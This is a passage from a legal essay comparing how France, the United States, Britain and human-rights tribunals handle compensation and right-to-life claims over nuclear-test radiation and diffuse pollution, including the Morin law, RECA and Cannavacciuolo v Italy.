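Neither L.C.B. nor the European Court could connect her leukaemia to her father's service. A legislature can remove the need to prove such a connection by creating a presumption of causation, a rule that treats a listed illness as the result of an exposure. The United States did this in 1990 for people who had taken part in its nuclear tests or lived downwind of them, and did not allow officials to rebut the presumption. France created a weaker presumption in 2010 that officials could rebut, and they did so in almost every case. Britain offered its veterans only the ordinary war pension, and about a thousand of them sued for damages instead.

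### The arithmetic of "more likely than not"

To win damages in England, a claimant must show that the defendant's negligence more likely than not caused the injury. For a cancer that looks the same whatever its cause, the evidence is usually statistical. Of the people who received the same dose and developed the disease, some would have stayed healthy without the radiation. Epidemiologists call their share of the total the probability of causation, and calculate it by dividing the extra cases by all the cases.

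On the rough figures used for Port Hope, 100 mSv adds about one cancer per hundred people, about forty of whom would develop cancer anyway. That makes the probability of causation one in 41, or a little over 2 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent when the extra cases equal the ordinary ones, which on a straight-line estimate takes about 4,000 mSv, a dose that kills many people within weeks if they receive it in a short time.

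The necessary dose is much lower for leukaemia, which is rare and unusually sensitive to radiation, and lower for people exposed as children. But most veterans and islanders could not have met the ordinary standard of proof, even with a perfect record of their doses.

### The Morin law and its "negligible" risks

*French Compensation System for Victims of Nuclear Tests* (Mashimo) traces the French law to associations of veterans and Polynesians that formed from 2001 onwards. Their members filed hundreds of lawsuits, and in several the judges reversed the burden of proof. The associations wanted Parliament to reverse it for everyone, on the American model.

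In November 2008, the Ministry of Defence proposed a draft that put the burden of disproving causation on the State, but only for people who had received at least 50 mSv by the ministry's own assessment. The associations objected, and the threshold was dropped. The law of 5 January 2010, known as the Morin law after the defence minister Hervé Morin, instead required claimants to have been in a listed area during a listed period and to have one of 18 listed cancers. Causation was presumed for anyone who met these conditions, unless the risk attributable to the tests was "negligible".

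Nearly all claimants lost because of that exception. The compensation committee set up under the law used American software that calculates the probability of causation from a person's dose, age, sex and diagnosis, and the committee treated anything under 1 per cent as negligible. On the rough figures above, 1 per cent corresponds to about 40 mSv for all cancers combined. The actual dose varies widely with the type of cancer and the age at exposure, but the ministry had in effect regained something close to the threshold it had given up.

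In the first three and a half years, 11 of 840 applicants succeeded, a rejection rate of 98.7 per cent. This rate understates how restrictive the law was, because one veterans' association told the National Assembly that it was holding back more than 1,200 other files because it considered them hopeless. A representative of another association discouraged members from submitting claims to what he called the committee's "guillotine".

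Parliament amended the law in 2013 to extend the listed area to the whole of French Polynesia and make the compensation committee independent of the ministry, while the government lengthened the list to 21 cancers. The exception for negligible risks remained, and the results hardly changed. The Sénat's *Indemnisation des victimes des essais nucléaires menés entre 1960 et 1996* (2026), a summary by the upper house of the French Parliament, says that only 3 per cent of 1,216 claims led to payment between 2010 and 2017.

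### One claimant with a listed cancer

Suppose a woman of 30 was living near Papeete in July 1974, when the Centaure cloud reached Tahiti, and developed breast cancer decades later. She can prove where she lived and her illness. The atomic energy commission estimated in 2006 that adults in her area received 0.5 mSv. Assume that other fallout that year added very little.

Before 2017 she would have lost, since her probability of causation was far below 1 per cent. A bill then before Parliament would have lowered the cut-off to 0.3 per cent, or about 12 mSv on the same rough figures, but that would not have helped her. In February 2017 a joint committee of deputies and senators deleted the exception for negligible risks. In June the Conseil d'État advised that the State could now rebut the presumption only by showing that an illness was caused solely by something else, in particular because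 the person had not been exposed at all. The woman had been slightly exposed, so she should have won.

This short, generous period ended in May 2018, when the compensation committee on its own initiative adopted a new threshold of 1 mSv in a year, described as provisional. Parliament later confirmed it by law. According to Mashimo, the committee applied it by looking first for a personal dose record, which a civilian in Papeete would not have. If there was none, it looked for radiation measurements from the area or a dose reconstructed from the atomic energy commission's 2006 tables. The woman's 0.5 mSv was below the threshold, so the committee would have treated the presumption as rebutted and refused her claim.

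If her daughter had been two at the time and had also developed a listed cancer, the daughter would have received compensation, because the same tables put small children's dose at 1.2 mSv. The test is very unlikely to have caused either cancer. On the rough figures, the probability that a 1 mSv dose caused a given cancer is about one in 4,000. Regulators chose 1 mSv as a public limit for exposures they can control, not as the point at which radiation becomes harmful. The refusal of the mother's claim also depended on a dose estimate that later researchers dispute.

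Writers on the scheme disagree about who had to prove the dose. Verfassungsblog's *How To Dismantle an Atomic Bomb Legacy* (2025) says claimants had to prove they had received 1 mSv, whereas Mashimo describes the committee as rebutting a presumption in the claimants' favour. Mashimo is right about the form of the law, but the difference was small in practice. A claimant whose district fell below 1 mSv in the tables had to show that the tables were wrong, and the State had not published the raw data behind them.

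The new rule still helped many people. According to the Sénat, the success rate after 2017 was 44.2 per cent, and by 2025 the scheme had accepted 1,538 claims and paid out €108 million, or about €70,000 per claim. Since 2010 it has paid a little under €7 million a year, less than the €10 million a year the government originally budgeted. Hardly any of the money has gone to Algeria, where France carried out its first 17 tests. Of the 1,026 people recognised by the time of the compensation committee's report for 2023, 607 were from mainland France, 417 were Polynesian and two were Algerian, according to Verfassungsblog. The Ministry of Defence has estimated that 40,500 people lived in and around Reggane, about ten kilometres from the Algerian atmospheric tests.

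### The 2025 inquiry and the 2026 reform

A French National Assembly inquiry reported on 10 June 2025 that the Morin law had failed. According to the Sénat's summary of the report, first the exception for negligible risks and later the 1 mSv threshold had served to limit spending and had unjustly excluded victims. The inquiry wanted France to treat compensation as a matter of State responsibility rather than solidarity, to pay relatives for their own losses, and to recognise people exposed in the womb.

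The inquiry's chairman, Didier Le Gac, and its rapporteur, the Polynesian deputy Mereana Reid Arbelot, turned these proposals into a bill, which both houses passed unanimously at first reading. The government then tried to rewrite it, according to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026), but the National Assembly gave it final approval on 1 December 2026. Báo Mới's *Quốc hội Pháp mở rộng diện bồi thường cho nạn nhân* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency report, gives the vote as 203 to none, with 99 abstentions.

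The Sénat's *Proposition de loi visant à reconnaître les victimes* (2026), which the upper house approved in May, abolishes the 1 mSv threshold and gives anyone who meets the conditions of place, period and disease an irrebuttable presumption of exposure. For the atmospheric tests, a claimant must have spent at least six months in French Polynesia between July 1966 and the end of 1974. For the underground tests, the presumption covers only the two test atolls and areas where the State has monitored people's health. People whose claims failed under the old rules have six years to apply again, and the woman from Papeete would now be paid.

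France will therefore pay for a large number of cancers that the tests did not cause. If each of the roughly 125,000 people then living in French Polynesia had received 5 mSv, which is a generous assumption, the usual rough estimate is that about 60 cancers would result. The campaign group ICAN France, in an account included in LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026), expects that nearly 15,000 more people could now gain recognition. Even if that figure is much too high, and allowing for veterans with larger doses, most recipients would have fallen ill anyway.

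The government was right to raise concerns about the reform's scientific basis. But nobody can identify the 60, so a scheme that pays them has to pay many others as well. The alternative, paying each patient in proportion to the probability of causation, would give the average claimant less than €100 at these doses. The Sénat's text avoids this difficulty by defining a qualifying disease as one that gives material form to the risk of exposure that the State created. The payment then recognises that France exposed the patient to fallout without asking, and France does not have to accept that the fallout caused a particular tumour.

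The Sénat suggested that the reform would cost about €350 million for past cases and a little over €100 million a year for new ones, but warned that the total was hard to estimate. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, put the cost at €2.3 billion over ten years, according to Báo Mới, though Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) gives the same sum over 10 to 20 years. Part of the money is for Polynesia's health insurance fund, which has been paying for the treatment of these illnesses itself.

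### The American Act

American civilians also tried the courts first. In *Allen v. United States*, nearly 1,200 people blamed their own or their relatives' cancers on fallout from the Nevada test site. A federal judge tried 24 representative claims and in 1984 found for the plaintiffs in ten of them, after easing the normal rules on proof of causation. An appeal court reversed his decision in 1987, holding that the government was immune because officials had discretion over how to conduct the tests. It did not decide whether fallout had caused the cancers.

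Congress responded with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which apologised to the people affected and offered them fixed payments. To qualify, a "downwinder" had to have lived in a listed county for a set time during the atmospheric tests and developed a listed disease. Mashimo calls this a conclusive presumption, because once a claimant has proved place, period and disease, officials cannot argue that the dose was too low or that something else caused the illness. The payments were originally $50,000 for downwinders, $75,000 for on-site test participants and $100,000 for uranium miners.

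By the time the programme lapsed in June 2024, it had approved about 41,000 claims and paid roughly $2.6 billion. The average payment was close to the French one, but the United States had paid more than 25 times as many people. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the presumption, since many of the American recipients were uranium workers and more people lived downwind of Nevada than in Polynesia. Still, the French scheme approved so few claims in its early years that population cannot be the main reason for the gap.

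Under a conclusive presumption, disputes about who deserves to be paid become disputes about which places and diseases the law should cover. The 1990 Act covered parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona but left out downwinders in New Mexico, where the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. Congress added New Mexico in July 2025, when it revived the programme and raised the payment for downwinders and test participants to $100,000.

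The 2025 law also covers people who lived near Manhattan Project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, and they do not have to prove their dose either. Their position is much like that of E.H.P. and her neighbours at Port Hope. But the revival is temporary, and claimants must apply by the end of 2027. Because the programme depends on Congress, it is less secure than a right. In the year after the 2024 lapse, a person with a newly diagnosed cancer could not apply, however strong the claim.

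### Ministry of Defence v AB (2012)

The British veterans began their main damages suit in December 2004, more than forty years after the tests. English law gives a person three years to sue for an injury, counted from the date of the injury or, if later, from the date when the person knew that the injury was significant and attributable to the conduct they are suing over. A judge can set the limit aside if that would be fair.

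There were 1,011 claimants, and the courts examined ten lead cases to decide whether they were filed in time. The first judge allowed all ten to go ahead. The Court of Appeal stopped nine, and in March 2012 the Supreme Court upheld that decision by four votes to three.

The judges disagreed about what it means to know the cause of an illness. The veterans relied on a New Zealand study, which appeared only after they had sued, that had found unusual chromosome damage in men who attended the British tests. They argued that before the study they had suspected radiation but had not known that it was the cause. The majority held that a reasonable belief counts as knowledge if the person is confident enough in it to start preparing a case. Lord Wilson thought that someone who had already issued a claim could hardly say he did not yet know what it was about. The three dissenters thought that a belief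 without scientific support was not yet knowledge.

The majority also refused to set aside the three-year time limit, largely because the claims looked so weak on causation. The poor state of the evidence therefore counted against the veterans, even though it had not delayed the start of the three years.

Suppose a veteran with cancer becomes convinced in 1990 that the tests caused it. He has until 1993 to sue, but with no record of his dose and no study to rely on, he will probably lose, as the families in *Reay and Hope* did that year. If he waits for better evidence, he will miss the deadline. A veteran can avoid this problem only if he falls ill, or first suspects the tests, shortly before the science improves.

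Time limits make sense because witnesses die, documents disappear, and a defendant should not face lawsuits over an event indefinitely in case someone publishes a new study. The dissenters' approach would also have rewarded people for not consulting lawyers. But these reasons have less force when the disease takes decades to appear and the defendant is the State that decided whether to measure anyone's exposure. More time might not have helped the veterans anyway. Whenever they sued, most of them would have had trouble proving that radiation probably caused their illness, unless the courts relaxed the standard of proof.

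### Who has to prove what

| Route | What the claimant must prove | What can still defeat the claim on dose, cause or time |
|---|---|---|
| American Act | Place, period and listed disease | Only the deadline for applications |
| France, 2010 to February 2017 | Place, period and listed disease | A probability of causation below 1 per cent |
| France, February 2017 to May 2018 | Place, period and listed disease | Proof that the illness came exclusively from another cause |
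| France, from May 2018 until the reform | Place, period and listed disease | An estimated dose below 1 mSv in every year |
| France, 2026 reform | Place, period and listed disease | Only the deadlines for applications |
| British war pension, claimed long after service | A reasonable doubt, based on reliable evidence | Evidence that removes the doubt |
| English damages suit | Negligence that more likely than not caused the illness | The three-year time limit |

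Reversing the burden of proof does little for claimants if the State can discharge it with its own estimates. For most of the French scheme's history, claimants had to show the same three things as under the American one. The schemes differed in how officials could respond, and that alone was enough for France to reject over 98 per cent of claims despite a presumption in the victims' favour. In Britain, McGinley needed to raise only a reasonable doubt to win a war pension, and he still lost.

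These laws compensate people exposed to test radiation only if they become ill, without deciding whether the State was wrong to expose them. The Morin law did not mention State responsibility, and claimants who accepted its money had to give up any lawsuit over the same harm.

None of this protected anyone at the time. France passed its first compensation law 14 years after its last test, and the woman from Papeete would have waited 52 years for a rule that clearly covered her. Congress passed its Act in 1990, while the United States was still testing underground, but the Act covered only fallout from atmospheric tests, which had ended in Nevada in 1962. It therefore added nothing to the cost of the underground tests, which continued until 1992. If either country had adopted an irrebuttable presumption before its first explosion, test planners would at least have had a financial reason to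 move people away.

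## A diffuse-pollution claim that succeeded: Cannavacciuolo v. Italy (2025)

Compensation laws leave open whether the State did wrong. On 30 January 2025 the European Court ruled that Italy had violated the right to life (Article 2) of seven people who had lived for years among illegally dumped and burning waste around Naples. They won without proving that the waste had made any of them ill. According to *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a note from the London barristers' chambers FTB, this was the first time the Court had found a violation of Article 2 over pollution. Its earlier right-to-life judgments on environmental hazards had mostly concerned sudden disasters such as floods and mudslides.

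### The Land of Fires

The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) describes the pollution of the Terra dei Fuochi, or "Land of Fires", an area of 90 municipalities in the provinces of Naples and Caserta with about 2.9 million inhabitants. Since the 1980s, criminal groups, businesses and ordinary residents have dumped, buried and burned waste there. Much of the hazardous waste came from industry in northern Italy, which saved money on disposal. The criminals tipped it into quarries, mixed it into compost or buried it under fields that farmers kept using. Fires released dioxins, toxic compounds that persist for years, some of which are known to cause cancer. At one site in Acerra in 2006, the dioxin level was 100,000 times the legal limit.

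In March 1996 a parliamentary commission reported that the Italian authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988, and cited local figures showing that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities. In October 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups, whom the judgment calls C.S., told a second commission how the waste trade worked. He said, for example, that highway construction in 1988 had given the groups about 240 hectares of excavated land to fill with hazardous waste. The State kept this testimony secret until October 2013.

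From 2004, researchers reported higher cancer death rates in the places with the most illegal dumping. A 2007 study involving the World Health Organization found that cancer deaths and birth defects were most common where dumping and burning had been worst, but listed infections and smoking as possible contributing factors. People exposed to radiation usually have to rely on the same kind of evidence.

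The US Navy, which had personnel living around Naples, ran its own tests. In 2008 it advised those living off base to use bottled water even for brushing their teeth, and in 2011 it recommended that new arrivals live above the ground floor. The Court noted that the Navy had taken these precautions even though it could get only limited information from the Italian authorities.

### Seven of thirty-four

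Only seven of the 34 applicants got a ruling on the merits.

| Applicants | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stopped answering the Court's letters | 4 | Struck out |
| Associations | 5 | Inadmissible, no standing |
| People who lived, or whose relatives had lived, outside the 90 municipalities | 9 | Inadmissible, not victims |
| People who had moved away or whose relatives had died, and who applied too late | 9 | Inadmissible, out of time |
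| Residents of the 90 municipalities | 7 | Violation of Article 2 |

Italian ministers had drawn up the list of municipalities between 2013 and 2015, and the Court followed it strictly. Some of the excluded applicants said that listed municipalities surrounded theirs, and smoke crosses municipal boundaries. A Senate committee had also acknowledged that the list rested on presumptions. The Court replied that the authorities were better placed to assess which areas were affected, and that it did not have enough evidence to add to the list. Relying on an official list makes it easy for people in the listed areas to show that they are victims, but also gives the State some control over who can complain.

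The time limit for applying, then six months, was harsh on bereaved families. For people who still lived in the area, the Court treated the pollution as a continuing situation, so the six months had not begun, and they won. For those who had left, or whose relatives had died earlier, the Court counted the six months from the end of 2013, by which time the government had officially recognised the problem and C.S.'s testimony was public. They lost because they did not apply until between October 2014 and April 2015.

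The Court rejected the associations' claims because only human beings have lives and health to protect. It had let an association act for its members in the Swiss climate case, but it now limited that exception to climate change. Judge Krenc voted with the majority but found the distinction hard to justify, because widespread pollution, like climate change, has no clear boundaries and may burden future generations. He saw solid arguments for hearing claims from associations that national courts had already allowed to represent their members.

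All seven judges agreed that Italy had violated the right to life. They split six to one, with Judge Serghides dissenting, on the associations and on the decision not to rule separately on several other complaints, including those about private life and the lack of effective remedies.

### Exposure instead of diagnosis

Italy argued that each applicant needed conclusive scientific proof that the pollution had caused a particular illness. Because cancer has many causes, almost nobody could have met that standard. Italy also wanted the Court to consider the case only under Article 8, on private and family life, which the Court has usually applied to pollution. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*, identifies the judgment's focus on the right to life as one of its notable features.

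Under Article 2, the Court asked whether the applicants faced a "real and imminent" risk to life. It found the risk real, meaning "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable", because the pollutants included known carcinogens and official reports had warned about them for decades. Italy did not appear to dispute that such substances endanger life. The Court found the risk imminent, meaning close in space and time, because the applicants had lived for a long time in listed municipalities where the pollution was "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable".

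The exposure therefore has to be imminent, but the illness does not. Someone who is breathing dioxins can complain now, even if any cancer would take twenty years to appear. The Committee had left this point unclear in *Bordes and Temeharo*, and the Court's answer is probably the most useful part of the judgment for people exposed to radiation.

Once the applicants had shown such a risk, the Court did not require them to link it to a specific disease. By their own account, six of the seven had cancer or another illness, and doctors had found dioxin contamination in the seventh, Mario Cannavacciuolo. The same reasoning would also cover a healthy neighbour, but the Court has not yet had to apply it to one.

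It is less clear whether the reasoning covers pollution from a single source. The Court contrasted the Italian case with *Brincat*, its asbestos case, in which one substance came from one identifiable place. It may be reasonable to ask for less proof when dozens of pollutants come from thousands of sites, since nobody could trace them all. But fallout from a nuclear test has one source, so a government could argue that the stricter approach in *Brincat* still applies.

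The Court also held that uncertainty about the effects on a particular person cannot cancel the State's duty to protect, because investigating the danger is one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a State could neglect to investigate and then rely on its own ignorance. This rule would have helped the British test veterans whose doses nobody measured. But the Court relied on the fact that the Italian authorities had long known about the general risk, so the rule does not cover a danger that nobody had good reason to suspect.

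### Why Italy's measures were not enough

The Court then asked, as in *L.C.B.*, whether the State had done all that could have been required of it. It said Italy should have found out where the pollution was and how bad it was, dealt with the risks, studied the health effects, acted against the dumping and burning, and kept residents informed. The government could choose its methods, but it had to show that it had acted diligently. This is much better for applicants than the *Tauira* decision, which required the Polynesians to show that France's precautions were inadequate.

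Italy relied almost entirely on what it had done since December 2013, when it first passed a law requiring systematic mapping of the contamination. By then the authorities had known about important parts of the problem for about twenty years. The law covered only farmland and irrigation water, and in 2021 officials had still not begun testing some of the plots they had identified. A 2019 report on the regional clean-up programme, which also covered other kinds of pollution, found that work was complete at only 3 per cent of sites.

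Until 2015 most environmental offences were minor ones with short limitation periods, which made it hard to convict anyone. The Court was also "struck" by the length and breadth of the secrecy over C.S.'s testimony. It credited Italy with better cancer screening, police patrols and some successful prosecutions, but found the overall response late and poorly coordinated.

Italy also argued that the applicants should have gone to the Italian courts first. The Court answered that damages would not remove waste or clean up land. Residents could ask the environment minister to act, but the minister had full discretion to refuse. Italy could not point to anyone who had obtained protective measures that way.

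### What Italy has to do by 2027

The European Court of Human Rights ordered Italy to adopt a comprehensive strategy with timetables and resources, create an independent body to monitor it, and set up a single public source of information about the pollution and the clean-up. The court used its pilot-judgment procedure, which is meant for problems that produce many similar cases. Another 36 applications from about 4,700 people were already pending.

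Italy has two years from the date the judgment became final. A judgment of this kind normally becomes final after three months unless a party asks for a rehearing, which would put the deadline at the end of April 2027. Italy therefore still had time left in December 2026. The Court postponed its ruling on damages until after the deadline, and so far it has awarded the winning applicants only their costs, €40,000 in all.

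Italy's record of complying with earlier rulings is not encouraging. After a 2012 judgment about uncollected rubbish in the same region, the authorities had removed less than 2 per cent of the old stockpile by February 2018 and almost 20 per cent by 2021. In 2015 the European Union's court fined Italy €20 million, plus €120,000 a day until it complied with an earlier ruling on the region's waste. Italy was still paying the daily penalty in September 2019.

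### Pesticides in Paraguay

The Committee had found a similar violation six years earlier. *Human Rights and the Environment*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, describes that decision as the Committee's first on the duty to protect people from environmental degradation under the right to life. According to Le Moli (2020), the Committee had not previously recognised a link between environmental protection and a life with dignity.

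The UN Human Rights Committee's *Norma Portillo Cáceres and others v Paraguay* (2019) concerned two related farming families in Colonia Yerutí, a settlement surrounded by large soybean farms. The farms sprayed pesticides right up to the families' homes, although the law required a buffer of 100 metres. Residents had complained to the authorities every planting season but never received a reply. On 6 January 2011 Rubén Portillo Cáceres, aged 26, died on the way to hospital after several days of vomiting and fever. Over the next week, 22 other residents went into hospital with similar symptoms.

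Inspectors found banned pesticides in the family's well. In April 2011 a Paraguayan court ruled that the State had failed in its duty to protect the residents and ordered two agencies to enforce the rules. The agencies did not, and the spraying continued. Prosecutors and the attorney general's office asked four times for an autopsy, but nobody performed one.

Paraguay told the Committee that the complainants' blood and urine tests were normal, but it did not produce the results. The Committee replied that complainants do not bear the whole burden of proof when only the State has access to the evidence. It concluded that the spraying was a "reasonably foreseeable threat" to the complainants' lives and that Paraguay had violated the Article 6 rights of both the man who died and those who survived.

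Paraguay had not disputed that the complainants were victims. The Committee therefore did not discuss whether the threat was imminent, and it did not change its Woensdrecht and Polynesian decisions.

The Paraguayan complainants fell ill together, soon after a known exposure, and some of the poison was in their well. People exposed to low doses of radiation rarely have such direct evidence. The Italian applicants didn't have it either, but they had an official list of affected places and more than twenty years of parliamentary reports. In both cases much of the best evidence came from the State, and a Paraguayan ministry had even accepted responsibility for the lack of oversight. The nuclear complainants faced governments that denied any danger, and they had few official documents to contradict them.

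### Port Hope, Mururoa and L.C.B. today

E.H.P. would gain the most from the newer decisions. She and her neighbours lived beside waste that the Canadian regulator had located, and their exposure was continuing. She lost because she had not sued anyone, but in the later Paraguayan case the Committee said that complainants need only try remedies that offer a reasonable prospect of redress suited to the harm. If the Committee also followed the European Court, it would ask Canada for an example of a court order that had led to the removal of this much waste.

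But the Paraguayan families had won a court order that officials ignored, whereas E.H.P. had never gone to court. The Committee would probably still expect her to bring a claim under the Canadian Charter, which was new then and is now well established.

She would find it harder to win on the merits. Canada denied that the waste endangered life, and later health studies tend to support that denial. It had also started to clean up within about a year of discovering the widespread contamination, so in 1982 it could have shown more diligence than Italy. Her case would have become stronger with time, because by 2000 Canada had known about the contamination for 25 years and still had not chosen a permanent site for the waste, a delay much like the one the European Court condemned.

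Bordes and Temeharo would probably still lose. They lived about 1,200 kilometres from tests that had not begun, and France had not recognised Tahiti as a contaminated area. The European Court relaxed the rules on proving an illness, but applicants must first show a real and imminent risk. The Committee's approach to evidence held by the State would help them a little, since France controlled the atoll. But Paraguay had left serious allegations unanswered, while France gave a detailed defence that later research on the underground tests has mostly supported.

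Someone able to complain in 1974, when fallout from the atmospheric tests was reaching inhabited islands, would have had a better case on exposure, but would have had difficulty showing that the risk was serious enough. On the rough estimate used for Port Hope, even a dose of 5 mSv causes about one extra cancer in 2,000 people.

The European Court did not require the Italian applicants to prove that pollution had caused any one person's disease, but nobody disputed that dioxins can cause cancer. L.C.B. failed to prove that the exposure she blamed could cause her disease, so she would lose again.

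Her father might have won if he had developed cancer himself and the Court's jurisdiction had covered the 1950s. Scientists already knew that radiation causes cancer, and the Medical Research Council had recommended personal dose records. Britain could no longer defeat his claim just by pointing out that it had not measured his dose.

### Could Strasbourg help the Polynesians?

In November 2025, Ignacio Portela Giráldez argued on Verfassungsblog that the European Court's case law could help Polynesians left out of the French compensation scheme. The Court treats nuclear testing like other hazardous activities. People exposed to a serious risk do not have to prove a particular health outcome, so he questioned the scheme's list of qualifying cancers and its 1 mSv threshold. He also argued that States must provide redress that works in practice and give claimants reliable information about radiation.

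Portela Giráldez concedes that the circumstances of *Cannavacciuolo* are "hardly replicable". Italy had acknowledged the pollution, the applicants lived in municipalities on an official list, and the hazard was ongoing. He adds that the Court usually defers to national authorities on scientific evidence unless their findings are inconsistent, and that most of the dispute needs a political solution.

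The French compensation law arguably meets two of these conditions, because it lists the places and periods in which the State accepts that people may have been exposed. But a continuing hazard is missing. The atmospheric tests ended in 1974, the year France ratified the European Convention, so most of them took place before the Convention bound France. The Court would probably treat a complaint about the fallout itself as far too late, just as it rejected the complaints of the Italians who had moved away. Polynesians would do better to challenge a recent refusal of compensation, after contesting it in the French courts.

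Even then, the rule about serious risks would not help much in challenging the threshold. The threshold excluded the people with the lowest estimated doses, and a dose of 1 mSv adds roughly one cancer per 10,000 people. Those excluded could argue that the estimates were wrong, but it would be hard to call a risk of that size a serious threat to life. The French Parliament has now voted to abolish the threshold anyway.

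A claim for access to information is more promising. Portela Giráldez suggests that the Court's case law could require France to release the raw data behind its official dose estimates. He points out that McGinley and Egan lost because they had not used the available procedure. A Polynesian who had asked for the data and appealed as far as possible would avoid that objection, and under Article 8 would not have to prove that the tests had caused an illness.

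## Why the nuclear claims failed

The seven Italian residents won in 2025 because they had lived for years among pollution that their government had recognised. None of the main nuclear claims between 1982 and 2006 succeeded. Two came from people living beside Swiss power stations, who asked only for a court to hear their objections to the reactors' licences. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) and *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that they had no right to such a hearing.

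| Case | Body and year | What the claimants wanted | Why they lost | Merits reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E.H.P.* | Committee, 1982 | Removal of radioactive waste from Port Hope | Had not used domestic remedies | No |
| *Operation Dismantle* | Supreme Court of Canada, 1985 | An end to cruise missile tests | Link to any harm too speculative | No |
| *E.W.* | Committee, 1993 | A finding against Dutch preparations to host missiles | Not victims | No |
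| *E.C.W.* | Committee, 1993 | A finding against his conviction for blocking the road to a missile base | Conviction raised no right-to-life issue | No |
| *Tauira* | Commission, 1995 | A ruling against French underground tests | Not victims | No |
| *Danielsson* | Court of First Instance, 1995 | Suspension of a decision that cleared the tests | Affected no differently from other residents | No |
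| *Bordes and Temeharo* | Committee, 1996 | A halt to the tests until independent experts found them harmless | Not victims | No |
| *Balmer-Schafroth* | European Court, 1997 | A court hearing on the Mühleberg reactor | Danger not shown to be imminent | No |
| *L.C.B.* | European Court, 1998 | A finding that Britain should have warned her parents and monitored her health | Officials had no good reason to do so at the time | Yes, in part |
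| *McGinley and Egan* | European Court, 1998 | Records of their exposure | Had not used the available procedure | Yes |
| *Athanassoglou* | European Court, 2000 | A court hearing on the Beznau II reactor | Danger not shown to be imminent | No |
| *Aalbersberg* | Committee, 2006 | A finding against the Dutch view that using nuclear weapons can be lawful | Not victims | No |

### Objections that decided cases, and objections that did not

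Governments usually raised several objections at once, and a tribunal that accepted one often left the rest undecided. Some objections therefore appear in many decisions but determined the outcome of very few.

| Objection | Cases it decided | Cases where it was raised but did not decide the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is too uncertain, or too remote from the claimants | *Operation Dismantle*, *E.W.*, *Tauira*, *Danielsson*, *Bordes*, *Balmer-Schafroth*, *Athanassoglou*, *Aalbersberg* | None |
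| The science is disputed or does not support the claim | *L.C.B.*; parts of *Tauira* and *Bordes* | *E.H.P.* |
| The claimants skipped a remedy or procedure | *E.H.P.*, *McGinley and Egan* | *E.W.*, *Tauira*, *Bordes*, *Balmer-Schafroth*, *Athanassoglou* |
| The events came before the tribunal's jurisdiction began | Part of *L.C.B.* | None |
| Another international body has dealt with the matter | None | *Bordes*, *Aalbersberg* |
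| Defence or energy policy is for governments | None on its own | *Operation Dismantle*, *Aalbersberg*, *Balmer-Schafroth*, *Athanassoglou* |

Eight of the twelve claims failed because the danger seemed too uncertain or too remote from the complainants. Bordes and Temeharo had no measurements showing that radioactivity from the tests had reached Papeete, so they would probably have lost even if the alleged harm had been imminent. The Aalbersberg complainants, by contrast, would certainly have been in danger in a nuclear war, but they could not show that one was near. The UN Human Rights Committee also records the Dutch government's point that these complainants had waited years after the Supreme Court's 2001 judgment before complaining. The delay was hard to reconcile with their argument that the judgment had made the danger imminent.

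In at least half of the cases, governments argued that the claimants had not used all the remedies available at home, but this argument decided only the Port Hope claim and, in a similar form, the claim about British test records. The Dutch complainants twice took a case to their Supreme Court before going to the Committee, which gave the State less to object to, but they still lost.

Limits on jurisdiction affected few claims, but probably the strongest ones. The largest exposures came from atmospheric tests, most of which took place before the people exposed could complain to an international body. Britain accepted individual complaints only about events after January 1966, and France did not ratify the European Convention until 1974, the year its atmospheric tests ended. That left mostly complaints about missing records, a failure to warn, or the risk of leaks from underground tests.

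National judges sometimes refused to question defence policy, as the French Conseil d'État did when Greenpeace challenged the 1995 tests. The international bodies never rejected a claim on that ground. Their reluctance to judge defence policy may have made them stricter about imminence, but it cannot fully explain why the claims failed. Mühleberg and Beznau were civilian power stations that could become dangerous without an enemy attack, and their neighbours still lost because the danger was not imminent.

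### Six deaths that nobody can identify

A simple calculation shows why low doses of radiation fit so badly with a rule that only victims may complain. Regulators commonly assume that each sievert (1,000 mSv) adds about 5 per cent to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. On that assumption, 1 mSv adds about 1 in 20,000. If 125,000 people each received 1 mSv, about six of them would eventually die from it. (The rough figures used earlier for Port Hope and French Polynesia are twice as high because they include cancers that patients survive.)

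This is an illustration, not an estimate for any nuclear test. The 5 per cent figure is a regulatory extrapolation, largely from people who received much higher doses, so the true number of deaths at 1 mSv could be lower or higher.

Suppose that a quarter of the 125,000, or about 31,000 people, would die of cancer anyway. Chance alone could easily move that number by a hundred or more, so no study of the population would reveal the six extra deaths. The probability that radiation caused any given cancer death would be about 1 in 5,000.

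If a nuclear test gives each of 125,000 people a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from it, about six of them can be expected to die. A minister deciding whether to hold the test could reasonably treat six avoidable deaths as a strong reason not to. A complainant can rely only on her own risk, which is roughly a European's chance of dying on the road in a year. Filing jointly with her neighbours would not help, because the UN Human Rights Committee requires each member of a group to be a victim, so the whole group can fail to qualify despite the six expected deaths.

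The same numbers make it hard to demand individual protection from the State. *LCB v United Kingdom*, a case digest entry, comments that L.C.B. was "one of millions of people" within British jurisdiction and that resources are finite. This is a sensible reason not to expect officials to trace and warn everyone who faces a tiny risk, but a much weaker reason for exposing them in the first place, since a government can remove the risk to all of them at once by cancelling the test.

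### A danger that would kill everyone

Suppose the same 125,000 people receive no fallout but face a 1 in 20,000 chance of an accident that would kill them all. The expected number of deaths is still about six, and each person's risk is still 1 in 20,000. But the fallout will almost certainly kill some people, and nobody can say who. The accident will probably kill nobody, but if it happens, the victims are known in advance because everyone in the group will die.

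Each resident's chance of being killed therefore equals the chance of the accident. The State could not argue that the harm would probably fall on somebody else, and nobody would later have to work out which deaths the accident had caused.

The main obstacle would then be imminence. A 1 in 10 chance of an accident, spread evenly over fifty years, is about 1 in 500 a year, so there might never be a day on which a lawyer could call the accident imminent. Nor could victims wait and complain after the harm, as a cancer patient can, if the accident killed everyone.

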